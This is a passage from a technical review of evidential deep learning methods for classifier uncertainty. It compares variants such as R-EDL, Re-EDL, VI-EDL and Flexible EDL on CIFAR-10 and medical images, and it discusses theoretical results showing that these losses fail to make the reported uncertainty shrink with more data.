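The right side is the original EDL formula with evidence e_k / w, and the same substitution gives u. With W = 1, the evidence (4, 1, 0) gives the same opinion as (12, 3, 0) in the 2018 method. Tuning the prior weight therefore has the same effect as rescaling the activation function, unless the loss contains a term that depends on more than the opinion.

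For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues chose w = 0.1 by validation accuracy. Test accuracy was 83.1% at w = 0.01, 90.1% at 0.1, 88.5% at 1 and 86.4% at 1.5. The AUC-PR for detecting CIFAR-100 images varied less, from 85.9% to 88.1%, and peaked at w = 0.3.

### Dropping the variance term and the KL penalty

R-EDL also removes the variance term from the squared-error loss, leaving

L = sum over k of (y_k − α_k / S)²

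Dropping the variance term lowers the loss from 0.278 to 0.219 in the example with α = (5, 2, 1) and the first class correct. Chen and colleagues argue that this term makes the network over-confident because it reaches zero only with infinite evidence, and so keeps pushing the network to produce more. But the error term also reaches zero only with infinite evidence. For α = (e + 1, 1, 1), it equals 6 / (e + 3)². Unlike the error term, the variance term also falls when S rises and the mean stays the same.

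Without that term, the loss depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet, as cross-entropy does for a softmax classifier. But the mean still constrains S, because no α_k can fall below w. With w = 1, giving a class a probability of 0.01 requires S to be at least 100, so very confident predictions have a high strength.

Re-EDL removes the KL penalty on evidence for wrong classes, which R-EDL kept. Chen and colleagues point out that Sensoy and colleagues intended the penalty to shrink evidence when the network cannot classify an example, but it pushes the wrong classes' evidence towards zero on every training example. If a badly written 3 looks like an 8, some evidence for 8 is useful information.

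On CIFAR-10 test images, an EDL network trained with the penalty produced an average of 283 units of evidence for the correct class and 1.7 for all other classes combined. Without the penalty, the averages were 1,123 and 49.

When the wrong classes have no evidence at all, u and the largest mean probability carry the same information:

largest mean probability = 1 − u (K − 1) / K

The results for R-EDL fit this closely, since both scores give an AUC-PR of 85.0% for detecting SVHN. With Re-EDL, u gives a higher AUC-PR than the other score, at 89.9% against 87.8%.

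The Re-EDL paper tests all eight combinations of the three changes on CIFAR-10. The table gives both measures as percentages. The AUC-PR shows how well unfamiliar images can be detected from u, averaged over six sets of such images.

| w | Variance term | KL penalty | Accuracy | Mean AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (EDL) | kept | kept | 88.48 | 82.32 |
| tuned | kept | kept | 89.33 | 83.75 |
| 1 | dropped | kept | 88.25 | 82.36 |
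| 1 | kept | dropped | 90.20 | 84.50 |
| tuned (R-EDL) | dropped | kept | 90.09 | 83.73 |
| tuned | kept | dropped | 90.25 | 84.48 |
| 1 | dropped | dropped | 90.19 | 85.12 |
| tuned (Re-EDL) | dropped | dropped | 90.13 | 85.46 |

Removing the KL penalty alone accounts for 2.18 of the 3.14 points between EDL and Re-EDL. Tuning w adds 1.43 points when the other two terms are kept, but only 0.34 when both are removed and w just rescales the evidence. Standard deviations over five runs are about 1 to 2 points, so the 0.34-point gain could be noise.

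Removing the penalty improved detection even though the network became more certain about unfamiliar images. In EDL, the average evidence for these images rose from 29 units to 471. With ten classes, those amounts correspond to u = 0.26 and u = 0.02. Without the penalty, u therefore ranks inputs better, but its value on unfamiliar images is too low to indicate that the network does not know the class.

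The penalty also helps models detect noisy images. When Chen and colleagues added strong Gaussian noise to the test images, R-EDL, which uses the penalty, distinguished noisy images from clean ones with an AUC-PR of 93.5%, compared with 89.8% for Re-EDL, which omits it. Accuracy depends heavily on introducing the penalty gradually. Adding it to Re-EDL at full strength from the first epoch reduced accuracy to 13.1%, while phasing it in over ten epochs gave 90.1%.

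Chen and colleagues conclude that the essential part of EDL is its replacement for softmax. A softmax network trained with squared error had a mean AUC-PR of 81.3%. Replacing the exponential with softplus raised this to 83.5%, adding w to each exponential raised it to 82.4%, and doing both, as Re-EDL does, raised it to 85.5%. They explain that softplus and the added constant preserve information about the size of the logits, which softmax discards. Pandey and Yu preferred the exponential, but they judged it mainly by accuracy, which differs by only 0.3 points between the two activations on CIFAR-10.

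### Weighting the loss by Fisher information

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning*, keep W = K and the KL penalty but reweight the squared error. They argue that a one-hot label penalizes evidence for the other classes too heavily when an image is ambiguous. Fisher information measures how sensitive a distribution is to a small change in its parameters, and for a Dirichlet it is smaller for classes that already have much evidence. Their fitting term is

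sum over k of ψ′(α_k) × [(y_k − α_k / S)² + α_k (S − α_k) / (S² (S + 1))]

where ψ′, the trigamma function, is the derivative of the digamma function ψ. For α = (5, 2, 1), the weights are 0.22, 0.64 and 1.64. The correct first class contributes 60% of the unweighted loss but only 27% of the weighted one, so training concentrates more on classes with little evidence.

The method also adds a loss term that rewards a large determinant of the Fisher information matrix. The determinant falls from 1.25 for Dir(1, 1, 1) to 0.026 for Dir(5, 2, 1), so the term discourages high total evidence, including evidence for the correct class.

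The Fisher-weighted method's gain over EDL depends strongly on the baseline. The R-EDL paper lists CIFAR-10 accuracies of 89.2% for the Fisher-weighted method and 83.6% for EDL, and AUC-PRs against SVHN of 83.0% and 79.1%, respectively. When Chen and colleagues reran the main baselines under the same training settings for the Re-EDL paper, EDL reached 88.5% accuracy and the Fisher-weighted method 88.4%. The Fisher-weighted method was still better at detecting SVHN, by 85.0% to 82.3%, but its average over the six unfamiliar sets was slightly lower, at 82.0% compared with 82.3%.

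The advantage is larger in few-shot tests, where the classifier gets only a few examples per class. With ten classes and five examples of each, EDL achieved 62.5% accuracy, Fisher weighting 67.9% and R-EDL 70.5%.

### Deriving the loss from variational inference

Variational inference approximates a Bayesian posterior by choosing the closest distribution from a convenient family. Belief Matching, which Joo, Chung and Seo introduced in *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability* (2020), applies this to a classifier's output. It treats the class probabilities for an input as unknown, gives them a Dirichlet prior and treats the label as a single draw from them. With a flat prior, the loss is

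L = ψ(S) − ψ(α_y) + β KL( Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) )

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The first two terms are the expected cross-entropy. Apart from a constant, this is also the Posterior Network's loss, but Belief Matching uses α_k = exp(z_k) and no density estimate.

Unlike the penalty in EDL, this full penalty also covers evidence for the correct class, so the loss is lowest at a finite amount of evidence. For one example of the first class, the minimum is at Dir(1 + 1/β, 1, 1). When β = 1, this is Dir(2, 1, 1), the posterior Bayes' rule gives for a flat prior and one observation. When β = 0.01, it is Dir(101, 1, 1), the posterior after a hundred observations of that class.

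Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, derive a similar loss for EDL, called VI-EDL. They treat the one-hot label as a draw from a Gaussian centred on the class probabilities. This turns the fitting term into the expected squared error, so the whole loss is L_sq plus β times the full KL penalty, where β corresponds to twice the Gaussian's variance. In the running example the full penalty is 1.02, so with β = 0.5 the loss is 0.278 + 0.5 × 1.02 = 0.788.

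VI-EDL and Re-EDL are both motivated by the view that EDL networks output too much evidence, but Re-EDL drops the KL penalty while VI-EDL extends it to the correct class.

VI-EDL also replaces the last linear layer. For each class it learns a prototype vector, and the evidence depends on the cosine of the angle between the prototype and the input's features:

e_k = softplus( γ (cosine − m) )

The scale γ and the threshold m are learned. If γ = 10 and m = 0.5, features perfectly aligned with the prototype give 5.01 units of evidence, and features at a right angle to it give 0.007. The length of the feature vector has no effect, so an image that produces large but irrelevant activations gets no extra evidence. The evidence has a maximum for any given γ and m, but training can raise it by increasing γ.

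Tang and colleagues tested the two components separately on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images. All figures are percentages.

| Full KL penalty | Cosine layer | Accuracy | SVHN | Flowers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 66.9 | 33.3 | 65.1 | 61.8 |
| no | yes | 80.3 | 81.5 | 78.2 | 78.8 |
| yes | no | 73.9 | 82.5 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| yes | yes | 92.3 | 93.6 | 87.9 | 87.6 |

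Both components help, but the baseline in the first row is suspiciously weak. It uses the expected squared error with softplus evidence and no KL penalty, and reaches 66.9% accuracy. Chen and colleagues obtained 90.2% with the same loss, but they used VGG16 instead of ResNet-18 and trained for 200 epochs instead of 30. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from faster or more stable training.

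VI-EDL had a higher AUROC than Re-EDL on SVHN (93.6% vs. 90.9%), the flowers (87.9% vs. 86.5%) and CIFAR-100 (87.6% vs. 87.4%). These figures average 89.7% for VI-EDL and 88.3% for Re-EDL, but the paper reports averages of 91.3% and 89.6%. On CIFAR-100, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images also accepted 65.6% of unfamiliar ones under VI-EDL, compared with 57.7% under Re-EDL.

The largest gains were on medical images. Tang and colleagues trained networks on microscope images of blood cells and tested them on images of colon tissue, kidney tissue and abdominal organs. EDL's AUROCs were 31%, 43% and 15% respectively, so it was more certain about the unfamiliar images than about blood cells. VI-EDL achieved 72%, 76% and 77%. The Natural Posterior Network was next best on average, with 63%, 63% and 68%. Tang and colleagues suggest that medical images produce unusually long feature vectors,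 which an ordinary last layer converts into evidence. They illustrate this with a few images but do not repeat the component test on medical data.

### Is α = e + 1 optimal or optional?

R-EDL calls the choice α = e + 1 nonessential, while Tang and colleagues claim to prove that it is optimal. Their argument rests on a generalization bound, an upper limit on the expected loss for new inputs. With the same prior parameter w for every class, the bound has the form

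expected loss ≤ training loss + constant × L_h × M × C / √n + a term for sampling error

Here n is the number of training examples, and C depends on the size of the inputs and the network's weights. L_h limits how quickly the loss can change when the evidence changes. M is the largest total evidence the network may output. Tang and colleagues set M through a minimum uncertainty mass u_min:

M = K w (1/u_min − 1)

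For three classes and u_min = 0.375, M is 5 when w = 1 and 10 when w = 2. The product of L_h and M grows with w, so the bound is lowest at the smallest permitted w. Tang and colleagues require w to be at least 1 so that the prior's density doesn't concentrate at the edges of the triangle, and they therefore choose w = 1.

The result therefore doesn't apply to the values used for CIFAR-10 in R-EDL (0.1) and Re-EDL (0.8), because the requirement excludes them. A Dirichlet with parameters below 1 is a valid probability distribution, so excluding it is a modelling preference.

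Within the permitted range, the result also depends on holding u_min fixed, because increasing w then allows the network to output more evidence, which loosens the bound. If the limit on evidence were fixed instead, only L_h would change. Its formula contains β(2 + 1/w + 1/(K w)), which gets smaller as w grows, so a larger prior would tighten the bound.

The proof's final bound also keeps a factor M that should cancel. The complexity of the network's outputs is written as M times that of the outputs scaled down by M, but the bound on the scaled outputs' complexity contains a factor 1/M. Without the extra M, w again enters the complexity term only through L_h, and w = 1 is no longer the best choice.

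Even a correct bound would not show that w = 1 gives better predictions, because a smaller bound on the loss need not mean fewer errors or better detection. The bounded loss includes a KL penalty that changes with w, and the training loss also changes with w. Tang and colleagues report no experiment that varies w.

R-EDL makes the weaker claim that subjective logic allows any positive W and that a tuned value did better in Chen and colleagues' experiments. This could be true even if w = 1 minimizes a bound for a different loss over a different range.

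### Generalized EDL

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, classify the variants by prior strength, evidence strength and training objective. They interpret EDL's evidence as coming from a tempered Bayesian update, in which a label counts as 1/β observations instead of one, so β sets both the strength of evidence and the weight of the KL penalty. The table adapts their scheme and adds Belief Matching, Re-EDL and VI-EDL.

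| Method | Prior weight W | Term that fits the label | What the KL penalty covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | K | expected squared error | evidence for wrong classes |
| Fisher-weighted EDL | K | weighted expected squared error | evidence for wrong classes |
| R-EDL | tuned | squared error of the mean | evidence for wrong classes |
| Re-EDL | tuned | squared error of the mean | no penalty |
| Belief Matching | K | expected cross-entropy | all evidence |
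| VI-EDL | K | expected squared error | all evidence |
| Generalized EDL | falls as evidence grows | expected cross-entropy | all evidence |

The penalty in EDL applies to every training example, as Chen and colleagues note, although Liu and colleagues describe it as applying only to misclassified examples. Liu and colleagues also place Pandey and Yu's fix in this scheme, as a change to the number of pseudo-observations that an example contributes.

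Their own method, Generalized EDL, replaces the fixed prior weight with one that depends on the total evidence E = e_1 + … + e_K:

W = (K + c K E) / (1 + K E)

With no evidence, W equals K and the prior is flat. As evidence accumulates, W approaches the constant c. Most of the change happens early. For three classes and c = 2, a single unit of evidence lowers W from 3 to 2.25, and the evidence (4, 1, 0) gives W = 2.06 and u = 0.29. Varying W this way keeps the flat prior for unfamiliar inputs without diluting strong evidence when there are many classes. However, a prior that changes with the evidence is not a prior in the usual Bayesian sense.

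The weight of the KL penalty also changes. It grows in proportion to the sum of the average Dirichlet strengths from each epoch so far, instead of rising to 1 over ten epochs. It keeps growing throughout training, so the number of epochs also influences how much evidence the network outputs.

Liu and colleagues show that for large S, mutual information is approximately (K − 1) / (2S). For Dir(100, 100, 100) this gives 0.0033, which agrees with the exact value. With strong evidence, u and mutual information are therefore both proportional to 1/S and rank inputs the same way, provided W has settled at its constant value. Because both scores are computed from the same Dirichlet, their agreement does not establish that S reflects how much the network has learned about an input.

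On CIFAR-10, Generalized EDL achieved 90.2% accuracy, about the same as R-EDL. Its AUC-PR using u was higher than R-EDL's on SVHN (92.6% vs. 85.0%) but lower on CIFAR-100 (85.4% vs. 87.7%). These AUC-PR scores also varied much more between runs, with standard deviations of 6.0 and 5.1 points, compared with 1.2 and 0.3 for R-EDL.

### A more flexible output distribution

All the methods so far output a Dirichlet distribution, whose mean and strength S determine it completely. The probability of class k has mean m_k and variance m_k (1 − m_k) / (S + 1), so once the mean is fixed, changing S widens or narrows the distribution for every class together.

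Suppose a photograph clearly does not show a fox but is not clear enough to tell whether it shows a cat or a dog, and a clearer photograph would settle the matter. The distribution should then have one peak near "certainly cat" and another near "certainly dog". An EDL network cannot output this distribution, because its Dirichlet parameters are all at least 1, and such a Dirichlet has at most one peak. Dir(51, 51, 1) has a suitable mean but represents confidence that cat and dog are about equally probable.

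Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, use the flexible Dirichlet distribution instead. It is a weighted mixture of K ordinary Dirichlets:

density = sum over k of q_k × Dir(α_1, …, α_k + c, …, α_K)

The network now outputs the parameters α, a positive number c (unrelated to the constant above) and the weights q_k, which sum to one. The k-th component adds c to the parameter of class k and so moves towards that class's corner. A large c separates the peaks, and the weights determine how much probability each receives. The mean for class k is

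(α_k + c q_k) / (S + c)

where S is still the sum of the α_k. Setting c = 1 and q_k = α_k / S turns the mixture back into Dir(α), so the ordinary Dirichlet is a special case.

With α = (1, 1, 1), c = 100 and q = (0.5, 0.5, 0), the distribution is an equal mixture of Dir(101, 1, 1) and Dir(1, 101, 1). It has the same mean as Dir(51, 51, 1), but a different spread:

| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation, cat | Standard deviation, fox |
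|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(51, 51, 1) | (0.495, 0.495, 0.010) | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| Flexible Dirichlet | (0.495, 0.495, 0.010) | 0.486 | 0.010 |

An ordinary Dirichlet with this mean matches the larger spread for "cat" only if S is about 0.06, which also raises the standard deviation for "fox" to about 0.095.

Yoon and Kim tested the method with training data that was clean, noisy or long-tailed (some classes had far fewer examples than others). They report state-of-the-art uncertainty estimates across these settings.

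Flexible EDL's results were more mixed in Tang and colleagues' comparison. When trained on clean CIFAR-10 data, it had an AUROC of 82.2% on SVHN, compared with 80.4% for EDL and 90.9% for Re-EDL. On the flowers, it scored slightly higher than Re-EDL (87.3% compared with 86.5%). When trained on blood cell images, it averaged 49.0% on the other medical images, about the same as guessing.

It did better at distinguishing noisy test images from clean ones. At the strongest noise level, its AUROC was 89.2%, compared with 68.8% for EDL, 86.4% for Re-EDL and 98.6% for VI-EDL. These experiments do not include long-tailed data.

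### Comparing the reported gains

The same method, the 2018 version of EDL, performs quite differently on CIFAR-10 from one paper to the next:

| Paper | Network | EDL accuracy | EDL detection of SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-EDL | VGG16 | 83.6% | AUC-PR 79.1% |
| Re-EDL | VGG16 | 88.5% | AUC-PR 82.3% |
| VI-EDL | ResNet-18 | 82.0% | AUROC 80.4% |

EDL's reported accuracy is 4.9 points higher in the second paper than in the first, and its AUC-PR is 3.2 points higher, with the same method and type of network. These differences are about as large as the whole improvement from EDL to Re-EDL. Liu and colleagues took their baselines from earlier papers or released checkpoints, and compared against the lower EDL figures.

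The baselines in the VI-EDL paper also seem to be undertrained. Its ordinary softmax network achieved 82.9% accuracy, and an ensemble of five achieved 91.1%. In the Re-EDL paper, the corresponding figures were 90.1% and 92.6%. Pandey and colleagues reached about 95% with most activations. In the VI-EDL paper's comparison, VI-EDL was 10 points more accurate than EDL, so its better detection may be partly due to better features rather than a better measure of uncertainty.

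The Re-EDL paper provides the most controlled comparison because it retrained the main baselines with the same settings. Over the six unfamiliar sets, a single Re-EDL network had a mean AUC-PR of 85.5%, compared with 84.5% for an ensemble of five ordinary networks. This difference is smaller than the 1.4-point standard deviation between Re-EDL runs. An ensemble of five Re-EDL networks achieved 88.4%.

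## What the training losses make the network report as uncertainty

Researchers have judged these methods mainly by accuracy and by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. A network can do well on both even if its uncertainty mass u does not measure how much it has learned about an input. Several theoretical papers have therefore worked out which Dirichlet distribution minimizes the training loss, since a perfectly trained network would output that distribution.

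### Labels are not draws from a Dirichlet

An ordinary classifier can learn class probabilities because each training label is a random draw from them. If 70% of the inputs like x belong to the first class, cross-entropy is lowest on average when the network gives that class a probability of 0.7. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule.

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue that a network cannot learn a Dirichlet distribution in the same way. It would need draws from the correct Dirichlet, each of them a whole probability vector. Such data cannot exist, because the true class probabilities for a given input are fixed. The spread of the Dirichlet is supposed to represent the learner's ignorance of those probabilities, given its data and assumptions. The losses can only compare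 each Dirichlet with a single label.

Their simplest case is a coin. The input is always the same, and the network only has to learn the probability of heads. Suppose that 7 of 10 tosses were heads. The expected cross-entropy, averaged over the ten tosses and without any penalty, is as follows:

| Output for (heads, tails) | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Dir(7, 3) | 0.664 |
| Dir(70, 30) | 0.616 |
| All density at (0.7, 0.3) | 0.611 |

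The best output is complete certainty that the probability of heads is 0.7. The table would be the same for 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, because the average loss depends only on the proportion of heads. A Bayesian starting from a flat prior would give Dir(8, 4) after 10 tosses, with a standard deviation of 0.13, and Dir(7001, 3001) after 10,000, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

The result follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is never below the function's value at the average. Cross-entropy and squared error are both convex functions of the predicted probabilities, so moving all the density to the mean of the Dirichlet never raises either loss. Bengs and colleagues prove that, for any convex loss and any number of tosses, complete certainty minimises the averaged loss.

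### Adding a penalty for certainty

Most Dirichlet networks are also trained with a penalty on certainty, usually λ times the KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet. Bengs and colleagues compare this with ordinary Bayesian inference, where a single prior applies to the whole data set and loses influence as the data accumulate. The network's penalty applies to every training example, so it grows with the data and keeps its influence.

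They set two requirements for a suitable loss. The expected uncertainty of the best output should fall, or at least not rise, as the number of tosses grows. With unlimited tosses, the best output should converge to complete certainty about the true probability. They claim the penalised loss breaks the first requirement if λ is too small and the second if λ is too large.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, report an error in the proofs of both claims. The proofs take the differential entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point to be zero, but it is minus infinity. Such a distribution is therefore infinitely far from the flat one, so any positive λ rules it out. The argument about small λ fails because it depended on complete certainty still being the best output. The claim about large λ, that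 the best output does not converge to certainty, holds for every positive λ.

The correction does not make the loss any more suitable. With the expected cross-entropy and a flat prior, the best output for the coin is

Dir(1 + (proportion of heads) / λ, 1 + (proportion of tails) / λ)

With λ = 0.01, the output is Dir(71, 31) for 7 heads in 10 tosses and also for 7,000 heads in 10,000. For a single toss that lands heads, it is Dir(101, 1). The standard deviation of the probability of heads is 0.010 after that one toss and 0.045 after the 10,000, so the output is more certain after one toss than after 10,000.

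Short runs of tosses tend to have more lopsided proportions than long ones, and at a fixed strength a lopsided Dirichlet has a lower variance. The expected variance therefore rises with the number of tosses. If we measure uncertainty by variance, the loss also violates the first requirement for any positive λ.

The simulation in the 2022 paper appears to show something different. Bengs and colleagues used the squared error and measured the entropy of the best output on a scale from 0 for complete certainty to 9.97 for a flat distribution. For a fair coin with λ = 1, the entropy fell from 9.6 at 10 tosses to 3.2 at 100,000. It barely changed when λ and the number of tosses increased by the same factor. It was 4.87 for λ = 0.1 and 1,000 tosses, 4.94 for λ = 1 and 10,000 tosses, and 4.87 for λ = 10 and 100,000 tosses.

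These figures fit a penalty applied once to the whole data set instead of once per toss. With such a penalty, the loss would behave much like ordinary Bayesian updating, in which 100 times more data makes the distribution ten times narrower and lowers its entropy by about 3.3 bits. In the simulation at λ = 1, the entropy fell by 3.25 bits between 100 and 10,000 tosses. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that uncertainty doesn't decrease with more data, although the formula for the per-example penalty does support it.

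Bengs and colleagues consider making λ smaller as the data set grows. For the coin, setting λ to 1 divided by the number of tosses gives exactly the Bayesian posterior, Dir(1 + heads, 1 + tails). They object that someone outside the learner would then control its uncertainty. A more practical difficulty is that λ is a single number for the whole data set. A network that has seen thousands of cats and a dozen foxes would need a different λ for each animal, and another for unusual foxes.

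### Why another loss would have the same problem

The same three researchers then asked whether any loss could give the right incentive. Their 2023 paper, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, assumes for the sake of argument that a true second-order distribution exists. Class probabilities are drawn from it, and one label is then drawn from those probabilities. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, virtually no loss that compares the output with the label is proper, even under this assumption.

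Two bags of coins illustrate the difficulty. In the first bag, the coins' probabilities of heads are spread uniformly from 0 to 1. In the second, all the coins are fair. The correct second-order distribution is flat for the first bag and a spike at 0.5 for the second.

A coin drawn from either bag and tossed once lands heads half of the time. Any loss calculated from the output and that one toss therefore has the same average for both bags, whatever the output is. The same output is best for both, so no such loss can favour the flat distribution for one bag and the spike for the other.

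The argument depends on seeing only one toss per coin. If each coin were tossed twice, the two results would agree two thirds of the time with the first bag and half the time with the second. Several independent labels for each input would therefore give some information about the spread, but standard image data sets usually have only one label per image.

Shen and colleagues consider the 2023 result of limited relevance because Dirichlet networks train by KL divergence, which does not have the form the theorem covers. This is a good defence of methods that first construct a target distribution, for instance from the predictions of several networks, and then train a Dirichlet to match it, but it is less convincing for the other losses. A reverse-KL Prior Network compares its output with a target such as Dir(101, 1, 1), which is determined entirely by one label. Its loss therefore depends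 only on the output and that label, so the two-bags example applies to it.

### One optimum for several losses

The coin formula is a special case of a theorem by Shen and colleagues. They first show that several losses with different motivations are the same objective. Reverse-KL Prior Networks, Belief Matching and both kinds of Posterior Network all minimise the KL divergence from the network's output to a target Dirichlet for each labelled example:

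Dir(α₀ + ν e_y), with ν = 1/λ

Here α₀ contains the prior parameters, usually all 1, and e_y is again the one-hot label.

Let η(x) be the true class probabilities for x. Since reverse KL averages the targets' parameters when labels are mixed, the best output is

Dir(α₀ + ν η(x))

The theorem assumes unlimited training data, a network that can represent any function of x, and training that reaches the lowest possible loss.

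Suppose that the true class probabilities are η = (0.9, 0.08, 0.02), which have an entropy of 0.375. The formula gives the following outputs for a flat prior:

| λ | α | u | Probability of first class | Expected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | (9001, 801, 201) | 0.0003 | 0.900 | 0.376 |
| 0.01 | (91, 9, 3) | 0.029 | 0.883 | 0.416 |
| 0.1 | (10, 1.8, 1.2) | 0.23 | 0.769 | 0.627 |
| 1 | (1.9, 1.08, 1.02) | 0.75 | 0.475 | 0.848 |

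The network has unlimited data in every row, so its epistemic uncertainty should be zero, but u equals K / (K + 1/λ), which depends only on the number of classes K and on λ, which is chosen before training. The expected entropy, which is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty, also changes with λ, although the randomness in the labels is the same throughout. A large λ also distorts the prediction, because it pulls the probabilities towards the prior however much data there is.

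The formula also gives the same best strength, 2 + 1/λ, for a fair coin and a biased one if the mean of the Dirichlet is free to move towards the prior. This corrects part of the earlier analysis by Bengs and colleagues, who argued that the best strength depends on the true probabilities because a network gains less from being certain about a fair coin than about a biased one. Their cross-entropy example fixed the mean of each Dirichlet at the true probability.

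Shen and colleagues tested these predictions on real data and on an artificial set of three Gaussian clusters. They trained networks on samples of different sizes and measured accuracy and average mutual information on a separate test set. Accuracy improved with more training data, but mutual information stayed almost constant. In another experiment, the expected entropy changed with λ, as the formula predicts.

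Their default λ was 0.0001. With ten classes, the best strength is then 10,010, so the output for a familiar input should show almost no uncertainty (u = 0.001). The main danger is therefore that a network trained on very few examples will report as little uncertainty as one trained on many.

Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to treating the trained weights as certain. With a different training sample, the network would have learned different weights and made different predictions. A Bayesian neural network or an ensemble represents some of this variation, but a loss that compares one network's output with one label does not measure it.

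### How far the theorem applies

The theorem describes an ideal network. In practice, training may stop before the loss reaches its minimum, and an update for one example also changes the output for others. The theorem also does not determine how much evidence a network trained without outliers will report for an unfamiliar photograph, because that depends on how the network generalises.

Posterior Networks are a partial exception, because their normalized density limits the total evidence. If that limit keeps the evidence for an input below 1/λ, the density can influence u, and more data can lower u. But Shen and colleagues tested both kinds of Posterior Network and reported nearly constant uncertainty as a general finding.

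The theorem does not cover the forward-KL Prior Network or Fisher-weighted EDL. In Fisher-weighted EDL, the weights in the loss depend on the network's output, so the loss has no fixed target of this kind.

The theorem also covers the 2018 EDL method only in a simplified form. The original penalty of Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir applies only to evidence for the wrong classes, but Shen and colleagues use a KL penalty on all evidence, which gives the loss that VI-EDL later used. With the squared error, the ideal target is still independent of the amount of data, but it is no longer a Dirichlet and has no simple formula.

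This difference changes which output minimises the loss. If every input like x has the same label, the original penalty stays at zero while more evidence for that label keeps lowering the squared error. The optimum is therefore infinite evidence, whether there were ten examples or ten thousand. With mixed labels, each class is sometimes the wrong one, so the penalty limits the evidence for all of them. When labels are split evenly between two classes and the penalty is at full strength, minimising the 2018 loss numerically gives about Dir(1.12, 1.12), for which u = 0.89.

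The original loss is therefore minimized when u is close to 0 for unambiguous inputs and close to 1 for thoroughly ambiguous ones. This u depends on how mixed the labels are, which is aleatoric uncertainty, and not on how many labels there were. The simplification changes the details of the critique, but the main objection still holds.

### A reference for epistemic uncertainty

To measure how wrong a network's uncertainty is, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose comparing it with a reference distribution based on how much an ordinary classifier's prediction varies with its training data. The reference is the distribution of predictions for x obtained by drawing many training sets of the same size and training a classifier on each.

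For the coin, each prediction is the proportion of heads in one set of tosses. If the true probability of heads is 0.7, the reference has a standard deviation of 0.145 for sets of 10 tosses and 0.005 for sets of 10,000. The penalised cross-entropy with λ = 0.01 gives a standard deviation of about 0.045 for sets of any size, which matches the reference only at around 100 tosses. Choosing λ = 0.01 therefore amounts to assuming in advance that each input is supported by about 100 observations.

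Jürgens and colleagues argue that a Dirichlet network should at least come close to the reference if its design is similar to that of the ordinary classifier. They do not claim that the reference is the one true measure of epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the classifier's architecture, loss and optimizer.

They analyse two groups of losses. Losses in the first group, such as the log loss L_log, depend only on the mean of the Dirichlet, so they do not determine its strength. Re-EDL has the same weakness because it uses the squared error of the mean and no penalty. For η = (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) and w = 0.8, its loss is the same for the Dirichlet parameters (36, 3.2, 0.8) and (3600, 320, 80), although u is 0.06 for the first and 0.0006 for the second.

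The second group averages the loss over the Dirichlet. Without a penalty, a flexible enough network can again minimize this average by outputting complete certainty. This extends the coin result to networks whose predictions depend on an input.

For both groups with a KL penalty, Jürgens and colleagues prove that there is always some λ and some input for which the output differs from the reference. This theorem is fairly weak, since a well-chosen λ could still work. Shen and colleagues' formula is a stronger objection to the losses it covers, because it implies that no fixed λ can make the strength respond to the amount of data.

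Jürgens and colleagues then tested the losses on artificial data where they could compute the reference. Each input was a number x drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5. The label was 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), which lies between 0.5 and 0.9. They trained small networks with two hidden layers on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples, and estimated the reference from 100 resampled training sets. They tested on inputs from 0 to 1, so half of the test range contained no training data.

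Networks trained with the averaged loss and no penalty gave very narrow 95% intervals, close to complete certainty. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened the intervals, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there was no training data. Losses on the mean gave wider intervals in the run shown, but another run on the same data could give very different ones. Varying λ from 0 to 0.5 did not clearly reduce the distance to the reference in either half of the range.

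Another experiment repeated the training 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, with different initial weights. Under the averaged loss without a penalty, the Dirichlet parameters were still growing after 15,000 epochs, as expected if the optimum is infinite. Adding a penalty slowed this growth considerably. Under the loss on the mean, the parameters varied widely between runs, and a penalty reduced the variation.

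The mismatch where training data exist is stronger evidence against these losses than the mismatch in the empty half of the range. In the empty half, the reference measures the way small ordinary networks extrapolate. If they all extrapolate in the same way, the reference will be narrow there even though they have learned nothing about that region, so disagreeing with it is a less serious fault. The problem is also one-dimensional, with very noisy labels, so the size of the mismatch may be different for image classifiers.

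Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2023) found a similar problem in evidential regression, in which a network outputs a distribution over the mean and variance of a number. They showed that the output that minimizes a widely used loss is degenerate, so the method's good results probably come from how training proceeds and not from the loss itself.

### Defences of the outputs

In the method's defence, Jürgens and colleagues, who are among its critics, point out that out-of-distribution detection needs only relative uncertainty. The detector works if unfamiliar inputs receive a higher u than familiar ones, whether the values are 0.04 and 0.03 or 0.4 and 0.3. They suggest this probably explains why Dirichlet networks often do well on such tests.

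This answers the objection for detectors, but not for uses that depend on the size of u. At their optimum, two networks trained on the same data, one with λ = 0.01 and the other with λ = 0.1, output 100 and 10 units of evidence for the same familiar input. Cumulative fusion would then give the first network ten times as much weight as the second, although both learned from the same data. With three classes, their values of u are 0.029 and 0.23, so a rule such as "refer the case to a doctor if u exceeds 0.2" would trigger a referral only for the second network.

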